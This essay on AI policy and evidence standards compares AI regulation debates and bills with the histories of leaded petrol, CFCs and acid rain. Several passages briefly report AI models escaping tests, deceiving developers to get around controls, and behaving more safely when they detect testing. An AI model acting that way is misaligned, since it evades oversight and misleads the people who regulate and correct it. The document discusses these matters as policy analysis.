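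Casper and his co-authors add that industries have often demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation, and cite tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. Robert Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol fits this pattern well, but the conduct of Britain's coal and electricity boards fits less well, because they paid for a study of acid lakes and let independent scientists reach a conclusion that hurt them.

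Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, like a rule requiring food companies to print nutrition facts on the packet. The researchers accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would improve the understanding.

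They list 15 goals for such rules, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates AI systems |
| Documentation | Registering models; describing their purpose and scale; internal and independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; records of security, computing power and shutdown procedures |
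| Scrutiny of the documents | Redacted copies for the public and full copies for regulators; courts that can compare a company's documents with its competitors' |
| Other sources of information | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Nine of the 15 goals concern documentation because companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down. If an engineer warns a supervisor by email and someone is later hurt, the victim's lawyers can use the email in court. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be careful about what employees put in writing. If the law required companies to document risks, they could no longer choose to leave them unrecorded.

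Such a duty could also backfire, because a company that must report whatever it finds may look less hard or fill its reports with harmless generalities. The independent assessments and whistleblower protections are partly meant to prevent this, so the reporting duty would achieve much less without them.

### The case for evidence-led policy

Also in 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called the group's proposed milestones "unworkably vague" and objected that five of the 17 had not disclosed their ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks. In July 2025 the same 17 and three others published a more detailed article in *Science*, this time with a list of their interests.

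Bommasani's group wants evidence to guide policy and policy to produce more evidence. They point out that fields accept different kinds of evidence. Health officials usually want trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept forecasts from theory. For AI, the group emphasises marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

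They separate harms that are already happening, such as scams, fake intimate images and invasions of privacy, from those with only partial evidence, such as biological attacks and loss of control. Experts make very different predictions about the second group. Bommasani and his co-authors treat this disagreement as a reason for governments to seek more evidence, and make several proposals:

- Governments should encourage companies to test models before release, and outside testers should say who paid them and how much access they had.
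- Large AI companies should have to tell the public, as well as governments, about their safety practices.
- Governments should do more to monitor harm after release, for example through a database of incident reports like the one the United States has for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith should have legal protection. Many companies' terms of service currently forbid such tests.

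They also favour defences that would be useful whatever AI turns out to do. Better software security would also stop human hackers, and checks on the sale of biological materials would also hinder terrorists who don't use AI.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both describe how the tobacco industry exploited uncertainty, and both recommend independent testing, disclosure, monitoring and protection for outside researchers. They differ mainly on what should be mandatory and who should be covered. Casper and colleagues would require risk assessments, while Bommasani's group would encourage testing. Casper and colleagues also defend using a model's cost, or the computing power used to build it, to decide who must register, arguing that a mistake would only cause some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such measures alone.

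Neither paper settles what evidence would justify a substantive rule. One proposal is to agree in advance on commitments of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must do Y". An article in the newsletter Transformer, written during the SB 1047 debate, gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons. Its developer would have to make sure that determined users could not get such advice and that terrorists could not steal the model. People who disagree about whether that ability will ever appear can still agree on the restriction, which would apply only if it did. Bommasani's group also likes this approach. The Transformer article argued in 2024 that governments should make companies keep such commitments, but that nobody yet knew enough to write particular triggers into law.

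### Three arguments for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. Lofgren and her colleagues warned that SB 1047 emphasised hypothetical risks and could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, made a similar argument about discrimination by AI, calling regulation "a solution in search of a problem". Sceptics differ on policy, however, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, also signed the *Science* article, which called for compulsory disclosure.

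One argument for waiting is that early rules can target the wrong thing. Several proposals apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need only about a ninth as many in two years. An equally capable model could then fall outside the rule.

The usual reply, that regulators can update the threshold, works only if the law lets them move it in the right direction. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, says officials could raise the bill's 10²⁶ threshold but mentions no power to lower it.

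Casado's emphasis on marginal risk also helps in deciding what rules should target. The July bill partly adopts it, since it counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". But measuring marginal risk requires access to models and data on how people use them, and the companies control both. People who want to wait for those measurements therefore have a reason to support disclosure rules now.

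Regulation can also be harder on small developers, because a company with ten employees may need the same legal work as one with ten thousand. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors responded by setting three levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold would have to publish a report on it and report serious incidents. Companies would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit if, over three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would need an outside body to assess them continuously. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill targets only a "handful of companies".

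Exempting small companies is a good answer to the concern about cost, but it weakens the protection because it makes sense only while dangerous models are expensive to train. If training became much cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model and avoid most of the duties.

Rules may also outlast the fears that prompted them. In 1958 Congress forbade any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how chemists learned to detect substances at parts per billion and the Food and Drug Administration used the law against artificial sweeteners. Critics objected that the rats in the studies had received unrealistic doses, but the law made no allowance for dose.

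Legislators can reduce this danger with expiry dates and regular reviews, like those in the Montreal Protocol. Governments can also discard a precaution too easily. According to the same essay, President Trump ordered nuclear regulators in May 2025 to reconsider their assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, and the order cited no new evidence.

Some developers fear that reporting duties will lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This reply is strong if legislators read the reports fairly, but a developer might still worry that one frightening incident will outweigh a long uneventful record.

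### How good is the tobacco comparison?

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three quotations come from the debate about AI. One is from Lofgren's letter. The others are from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and from Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change in 1990 after dissenting from a White House panel on acid rain. The quotations sound alike, but honest and dishonest people can both say that the evidence is weak. The doctor was wrong because strong evidence already existed. The Surgeon General had reported the year before that smoking caused lung cancer.

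Tobacco companies also had their own evidence. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco, helped it play down the danger before he broke with the company and called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Around 1961, DuPont's toxicologists found that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals", seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. In both cases, a duty to disclose could have shortened the dispute without new experiments.

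The comparison is fair on this point, because AI companies also have test results, usage records and incident reports that outsiders cannot see. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

The comparison fails for the largest risks, because no company has data showing how likely a future model is to cause a catastrophe. Disclosure could reveal that an agent had escaped from a test, but experts would still disagree about what that implied for later models. Leaded petrol in 1925 is a closer match, because nobody had measured its long-term harm and the seller was paying for most of the research.

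AI companies also behave differently from the tobacco companies of the 1960s. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest ones were "clamoring for regulation". But a company can ask for regulation and still prefer a weak version. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) accused Anthropic of this over a draft bill the company had circulated in Congress.

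### Rules adopted while experts disagreed

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Between the two decisions, three people who later helped write the *Science* article led a review of AI policy at his request. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find when using their models internally. All developers of frontier models must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the Office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not require an outside audit.

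The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. A separate article requires reports to national authorities about high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent that escapes from a test without causing such harm might not count. California's law covers at least one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

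The White House took a voluntary approach. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later than the auditors, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist.

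| Rule | Evidence it produces | Who sees it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, internal risk summaries, incident reports | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the state sees the rest and publishes anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and national authorities | Yes, with fines |
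| White House accord | Outside audits | The company and its auditor; no federal law gives the public a right to see the results | No |

California and the EU can require companies to report, but rely heavily on them to notice and describe their own failures. The accord brings in outsiders who could check on them, but a company can withdraw. ARI and its allies warned Congress that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A law that combined compulsory reporting with independent auditors would address both weaknesses.

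The federal government has also restricted AI models informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of new models in 2026 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had since cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. No statute specified what evidence officials needed before requesting or lifting the limit.

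### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Evidence did change officials' minds. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Trump administration officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months before Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April. People who favoured waiting can fairly say that the government responded once it had evidence, but officials learned of those abilities because a company chose to announce them.

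Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much the government would have to show first. The table adds an older Senate bill and Anthropic's draft, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes it:

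| Proposal | What would have to happen before the government could stop a model |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Nothing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Nothing, because a developer could not deploy an advanced model until it met safety criteria |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model fails government safety standards, or the Commerce Secretary judges it unacceptably dangerous |
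| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Commerce Secretary finds in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Officials identify a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

The two bills at the top put the burden of proof on the developer, but Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal presented theirs as a way to gather evidence. The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to ensure that officials base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". Supporters of evidence-based policy could accept that purpose and still object to keeping every advanced model off the market until it passes testing.

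The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would not have to rely on the companies' own tests. It would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a model in an emergency, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes as a "serious and immediate danger".

Of the bills in Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the most justification from officials. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. If the developer challenged an order, the Secretary would have to justify it.

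Much would depend on how courts read "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". If a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths within the next five years, the risk is present today, but the deaths may be years away. The court that upheld limits on leaded petrol in 1976 let regulators act on a small chance of a grave harm. A judge could read this bill the same way or require the disaster itself to be close.

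The bill's routine assessments raise a harder problem, because an outside verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Forecasters who debated the risk of an AI catastrophe for two months still differed more than a hundredfold in their estimates, so two competent verifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

Other provisions would only generate information. The July bill would require incident reports, though its summary lists no protection for whistleblowers. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is intended to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents. Officials could start collecting such reports without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

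Testing models is harder to start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a similar framework proposed by OpenAI depends on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist". The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* cites the same gap as a reason to license private verifiers rather than rely on government testers. If the tests are poor, a rule requiring strong evidence of harm will let dangerous models through, and a rule requiring proof of safety may block harmless models or approve dangerous ones that pass.

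According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The UN panel on AI cites a doubling every four to seven months in the length of tasks that AI agents can handle. At that pace, agents would be handling tasks 6 to 23 times as long by the time the evaluators started work.

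## Which came first in each case, consensus or regulation

When governments adopted rules on lead, CFCs and acid rain, experts agreed on some claims about each hazard but not on others, so whether consensus or regulation came first depends on the claim. The table shows expert opinion on the five questions at the date of each rule. "Disputed" means experts gave conflicting answers, and "unknown" means most would have declined to answer.

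| Rule | Can it cause harm? | Is exposure or change occurring? | Is harm occurring because of it? | How large is the harm? | Would a given control reduce it at acceptable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health rule on leaded petrol, 1973 | Agreed | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed |
| US ban on CFC aerosols, 1978 | Agreed | Agreed | Unknown | Disputed | Agreed |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Agreed | Agreed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
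| European sulphur protocol, 1985 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed for lakes, disputed for forests | Unknown | Disputed |
| US acid rain law, 1990 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed for lakes | Disputed | Disputed |
| AI rules in 2026 | Agreed for accidents, disputed for extinction | Agreed that abilities are growing, unknown for exposure | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Before each of the five older rules was adopted, experts agreed that the substance could do harm but had not agreed how large the harm was. A government that waited for agreement that the substance could do harm would have acted at about the same time as governments actually did. Waiting for agreement on the size of the harm would have delayed or prevented all five rules.

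Scientific consensus did not reliably lead to regulation either. By 1981, there was broad agreement in European and North American assessments that acid rain was damaging lakes, but Congress did not pass a law to address it until 1990.

### The contestable entries

The lead row describes the EPA's health rule of November 1973, not its earlier rule to protect catalytic converters. In 1972, the National Academy of Sciences was not convinced that ordinary levels of lead in air raised the lead in people's blood, although exposure could arguably count as agreed because chemists had measured lead in city air.

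The aerosol ban is the only rule marked "agreed" in the last column, and that label applies only to spray cans, which had cheap alternatives. Producers had wanted a delay, so a stricter reader could mark it "disputed".

Historians disagree about when experts accepted that CFCs were already destroying ozone. Rowlands dates it to March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Grundmann argues that the panel agreed that ozone was declining but not on the causes. That is fair for the northern hemisphere but not for Antarctica, where the panel attributed the loss mainly to man-made chlorine. On either account, experts had not yet reached agreement when the Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987.

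In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, Grundmann (2002) thinks that governments used the ozone assessments to justify controls, but that public concern did more to bring about the controls. In early 1987 American campaigners in Britain won so much television coverage and prompted so many questions in Parliament that the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. The request shows that ministers felt the pressure, but it doesn't show that they changed their position because of it.

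The sulphur row is marked "agreed for lakes" even though Britain's electricity board still doubted in 1985 that acid rain had killed the fish, because most experts did not share that doubt. The 1990 row is also marked "agreed for lakes", but most of the law's benefit turned out to come from healthier lungs. For harm to lungs, the 1990 entry would be closer to "unknown".

The AI row covers California's SB 53 and the European Union's reporting duties. These rules mainly require companies to disclose information, so legislators could adopt them without first settling how dangerous AI is.

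### How rules helped to produce agreement

Experts often agreed on more after a rule than before it. Showing that the rule helped produce this agreement requires finding something they learned because of it. Regulation could have contributed in four ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

As refiners cut the lead in American petrol, average blood lead fell, which let researchers measure how much the petrol had contributed. Blood lead also rose and fell with seasonal petrol sales, which is strong evidence that petrol was a cause. Needleman and Gee add that children's levels fell quickly after the phase-out, in line with lead in the air. Researchers cannot tell from the fall which of the EPA's two 1973 regulations did more to cause it.

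**Paying for monitoring.** The 1979 convention on air pollution gave a permanent role to EMEP, a monitoring programme whose stations and models showed where each country's sulphur landed. This is moderate evidence that regulation led to funding for monitoring, because EMEP began two years before the convention. Governments can also fund research out of political concern, without any regulation. *Ozonforschung und Klimaforschung im Vergleich* (Conrad 2008), a German comparison of ozone and climate research, estimates that worldwide funding for climate research grew from €40 million a year around 1970 to €4 billion by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol's first binding limits applied only from 2008. Conrad thinks politicians paid because they wanted clear findings for difficult decisions, and that their interest made the research possible but hardly affected its results.

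Regulation gave firms a reason to develop substitutes. Once electronics companies knew that CFC supplies would shrink, they found other ways to make clean circuit boards. The evidence for this effect is fairly strong, partly because chemical producers had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. But the influence ran both ways. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives had made regulation easier since long before the treaty. Substitutes also help answer only the fifth question, because a better solvent shows that a ban is affordable but not how much ozone the old one destroyed.

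Regulation can reduce what companies gain by disputing the science. The aerosol ban gave American CFC producers a commercial reason to stop opposing international controls, but the evidence that it changed their position is weak. Grundmann says only that it "may explain" the change, and DuPont decided to stop making CFCs just after new measurements, which suggests that data mattered too. The public dispute also gets quieter when a company stops arguing, even if no one has learned more about the hazard.

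### Too much criticism, or too little

David Collingridge and Colin Reeve doubted that science could settle disputes of this kind. In their 1986 book *Science Speaks to Power*, they argued that it fails in opposite ways depending on the politics. In their "over-critical" model, people disagree about a policy, so each side has a strong reason to attack the other's evidence. Because a mistake could have serious consequences for somebody, critics demand far more proof than scientists normally ask of one another, and the technical argument goes on indefinitely. In the "under-critical" model, people already agree about the policy and accept evidence that supports it with too little scrutiny. McDonnell has redrawn the book's diagrams of both models in *Science speaks to Power*.

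In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, Collingridge compares a dispute over an industrial chemical with one over farm subsidies. In the first, workers point to scraps of evidence that the chemical is poisonous, and managers deny it. He questions whether this differs much from farmers arguing for their subsidies, even though only the chemical dispute seems to be about science.

According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates. He was more concerned about unequal funding, official secrecy and the domination of a field by a few people. Such domination is known as the "Kehoe problem", after the industry's chief researcher on leaded petrol.

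Leaded petrol fits both models well. For nearly forty years after 1926, few people contested its sale, and health officials relied on Robert Kehoe's work although the industry funded it. After the EPA proposed limits, opponents criticised the supporting studies one by one, and a panel of judges accepted many of their objections. Kehoe's studies had faced much less scrutiny while his conclusions suited the existing policy.

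The table is less useful for testing the theory that political conflict keeps science unsettled. If the theory is right, disputes should cluster around the questions on which a policy depends, and most of the "disputed" entries are in the last two columns, which cover those questions. But the table would probably look much the same if politics had no effect on the experts, because the size of a harm is harder to measure than whether a substance is poisonous.

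The order of events within each case is a better test, and it counts partly against Collingridge and Reeve. The CFC industry contested the ozone theory for more than a decade, while chemists became surer that chlorine destroys ozone. By 1986, Britain's electricity board had access to evidence from lake mud and said that new research had changed its mind, but the government was still outside the sulphur protocol. In both cases, while the policy was still in dispute, scientists made progress on a narrow question that a measurement could answer.

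The theory fits broad questions better. American agencies could not have used measurements to decide whether to write that acid rain had damaged "some" lakes or "many".

### Hazards that turned out to be harmless

Lead, CFCs and acid rain are well known because they proved harmful. If CFCs had been harmless, people might now cite the Montreal Protocol as a warning against regulating before the evidence is conclusive. Anyone who draws lessons only from real hazards will tend to conclude that early action is worthwhile.

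*Late lessons from early warnings*, the best-known collection of such histories, has the same bias. Only five of the 34 case studies in this European Environment Agency series describe precautionary action, and most of the others describe warnings that governments ignored. For the first volume, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none that they considered suitable.

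The agency's second volume therefore included a review of alleged false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. It built on their 2007 journal article with Krayer von Krauss, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

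They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, which gave them 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. For each one they consulted reviews by international bodies, then national ones, and then individual studies if there was no official review. Their full list divides as follows:

- 28 were real risks.
- 32 were still undecided.
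- 11 had never led to any regulation.
- 7 looked harmless only because critics had considered part of the risk.
- 6 involved a trade-off, in which reducing one risk could increase another.
- 4 were false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner reviewed ozone depletion and acid rain because writers in the 1990s had dismissed them as exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner classified both as real hazards.

The four false alarms were the cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, a plan to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. The campaign began after twelve soldiers in New Jersey caught a virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole population. British researchers then reported that four of six volunteers given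 the virus had developed minor symptoms and none anything worse, but the campaign continued. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials suspended the campaign over a possible link to a rare nerve disease.

In this case the experts agreed first and the government followed, as the linear model recommends, but the forecast was wrong. The case also illustrates what Collingridge and Reeve meant by too little criticism. Hansen and Tickner still hesitate to call the decision a mistake, because a real epidemic could have killed millions.

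They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their numbers are too weak to support this. They found four false alarms in 88 cases, which is under 5 per cent, but 32 of those cases had no answer yet. They classed another 32 as either real risks or false alarms, and false alarms made up one in eight of these. If half of the undecided cases proved harmless and the other half proved to be real risks, the share would be 20 out of 64, or nearly a third.

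The definition also leaves out much of what critics of precaution complain about, because it covers only whether a risk existed, not whether the rule was worth its cost. Acid rain counts as real because it harmed certain high-altitude forests, and it would still count if the controls had cost a thousand times as much as the damage. Yet the definition also seems to have been stretched to include other cases, since two of the four false alarms, the vaccination campaign and the extra maize, were not restrictions on a product.

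The sample is also a problem, because most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by people who wanted to show that regulators overreact. That makes the small number of confirmed false alarms more striking, but such a list cannot show what share of all precautionary rules were unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner also did not count missed warnings by the same method. They admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

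They also suggest that regulators can correct over-regulation quickly, but irradiated food is a poor example. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve new uses until the 1980s.

### Where AI differs

AI has no agreed measure of exposure equivalent to micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers cannot easily compare people who have had more exposure with people who have had less. Officials can count a model's users or the computing operations used to train it, but neither number measures how much danger people face. For example, a million people asking a model for recipes may create less risk than one AI agent with access to a power grid.

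Evidence about AI risk is also harder for outside scientists to obtain. Clair Patterson could measure lead without the Ethyl Corporation's permission, and scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect CFC-11 from factories in China. Outsiders studying the most capable AI models depend on what a few developers publish or are legally required to disclose.

AI also differs from leaded petrol in how fast it changes. The survey that linked petrol to blood lead took seven years, from the first samples in 1976 to publication. At the pace that the UN panel on AI cites, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would double 12 to 21 times in seven years, so an AI study that took that long would describe systems no longer in use.

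In 1980, Collingridge described a related problem, now called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, change has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, similarly argues that the conditions for understanding a risk often conflict with those for controlling it. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge did not expect forecasts to become good enough, so he favored making decisions that people can easily reverse and keeping several technical options open.

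Lead also affects the body in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but the *International AI Safety Report* found that AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves more safely during a test than afterwards, a rule that requires more tests could lead experts to agree on a wrong conclusion.

Some of the feared harms from AI have never happened. This was also true of ozone depletion in 1974, but Molina and Rowland could measure the relevant reactions in a laboratory and calculate what CFCs would do in the stratosphere. Nobody has a comparable theory for calculating the chance that people will lose control of an AI system.

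### Which mechanisms could still work

Monitoring has the best prospects. Because companies hold so much of the evidence, a reporting duty could reveal more about AI than it would about a pollutant that anyone can sample. Reports of incidents in real use would also avoid the problem of models detecting that they are being tested. But these reports could look complete and still be wrong, as the official reports on CFC-11 were.

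Changing people's exposure to AI could help researchers study common harms. If one country restricted an AI product and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare rates of fraud or youth unemployment, although they would have to allow for other differences between the two countries. This method would fail for a rare catastrophe. If a rule cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 90 to 95 per cent, so ten such years would give researchers almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked.

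Rules could also encourage companies to develop safer models, but it would be hard to tell when they had succeeded. Grundmann calls ozone a "tame" problem, because engineers could replace CFCs and everyone could recognise success, which meant returning atmospheric chlorine to its old level. He contrasts it with "wicked" problems such as crime or climate change, where people keep arguing about what counts as a solution. AI is closer to a wicked problem, because no accepted test can show that a highly capable system will stay under human control, whereas engineers can check that a circuit board cleaned without CFCs is clean.

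Reducing the reward for disputing the science was the weakest mechanism in the older cases, and it looks even weaker for AI. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company expected to sell the replacements. AI models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a rule that kept their best models off the market would give them more reason to contest the evidence for that rule.

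## Dissenters: who they were, how panels treated them and who proved right

Some scientists dispute evidence about hazards, as do companies with a product to protect. The scientists Clair Patterson, Fred Singer and Edward Krug each rejected a view that an official panel or most of their colleagues accepted.

| | Patterson (lead) | Singer (acid rain) | Krug (acid rain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he disputed | That typical levels of lead in the body were natural and harmless | That the evidence justified starting to cut emissions | That acid rain was the main cause of acidic lakes |
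| Who paid for the work | Research grants, with some early money from the oil industry | The White House commissioned the panel he sat on | Mainly the federal government |
| Place on the panel | Left out of the 1972 review; joined the next one, which printed his dissent as a chapter | A member, who wrote his own appendix | Worked on the federal research programme; the EPA later attacked his credibility |
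| What held up | Typical levels were far above natural ones, and low doses do harm children | Little, since later estimates put the benefits of controls far above the costs | Other causes explain about a quarter of acidic lakes in the East, but not most of those in the Adirondacks |

Patterson thought the official view was too reassuring, while Singer and Krug thought it was too alarming. A panel that assumed dissenters were helping industry would have misjudged Patterson, whose main claims later research confirmed. The panel could not have identified him as an exception by his funding either, because the American Petroleum Institute had supported some of his early measurements.

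Singer is the hardest dissenter to assess because he was judging whether to act. His opponents were right about the policy, but partly because of health benefits they had not emphasised.

These three cases can't show how often dissenters are right, because historians remember the ones who mattered. Miller writes that for every Galileo there are hundreds of "misguided contrarians, forgotten by history". People who raise alarms can be wrong too, as Bernhard Ulrich was about the death of Germany's forests.

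### What a consensus range left out

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range covered the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start sliding into the sea much faster. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the search for agreement had obscured this serious danger. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of their argument.

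Scientists had recently seen how that might begin. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. Ice-sheet models captured neither the breakup nor the speed-up. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres.

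The IPCC's summary mentioned that the ice sheets might contribute more. But its range was narrower than the 2001 report's, with a lower upper limit, even though new observations had shown how poor the models were. Anyone who remembered only "18 to 59 centimetres" was in effect assuming that rapid ice loss would add nothing. Oppenheimer and his co-authors suggested asking specialists for their own estimates, which would have shown policymakers how widely those estimates differed.

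The same thing had happened with ozone. Before 1985 most researchers discounted the reactions on cloud particles that turned out to cause the Antarctic hole, and almost no model included them. Some scientists worried about the omission, but the assessments generally played it down.

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply published in *Science*, disputed the criticism of the IPCC, saying that Oppenheimer's group had made "several misleading statements" about a premature drive for consensus. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) later attributed the difficulty of projecting West Antarctica both to new findings and to how the IPCC's authors were selected and worked together. Oppenheimer co-wrote both the 2012 paper and the original criticism, so the later paper is not independent support for the earlier one.

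Later research has not shown that the ice will collapse. Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* that two proposed processes, the fracturing of ice shelves by meltwater and the collapse of tall ice cliffs, could greatly raise projections of sea-level rise under high emissions. A newer study led by Dartmouth researchers, reported by SciTechDaily, judged one of the worst projections highly unlikely. But even if rapid ice loss never happens, the 2007 range was misleading because it made scientists look surer than they were.

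Scientists may also hold back for reasons unrelated to panels, such as reputation and funding. In 1978 John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalled that it was not obvious who was right, but that people treated Mercer's critics as more authoritative and cautious researchers seemed to win more funding. This is one scientist's impression, but surveys of published opinion would miss this kind of pressure.

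A panel can report a disagreement instead of leaving it out. In 2013 the IPCC gave no best estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, citing a "lack of agreement" between lines of evidence (quoted in Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, 2017, *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*). The same paper shows how unreliable a count of agreement can be. One research team found that 75 per cent of a set of climate abstracts endorsed the view that humans are causing warming. A second team found 28 per cent in nearly the same set, mainly because it did not assume that papers about the effects of warming or ways to limit it endorsed that view. Neither team found an abstract that rejected it.

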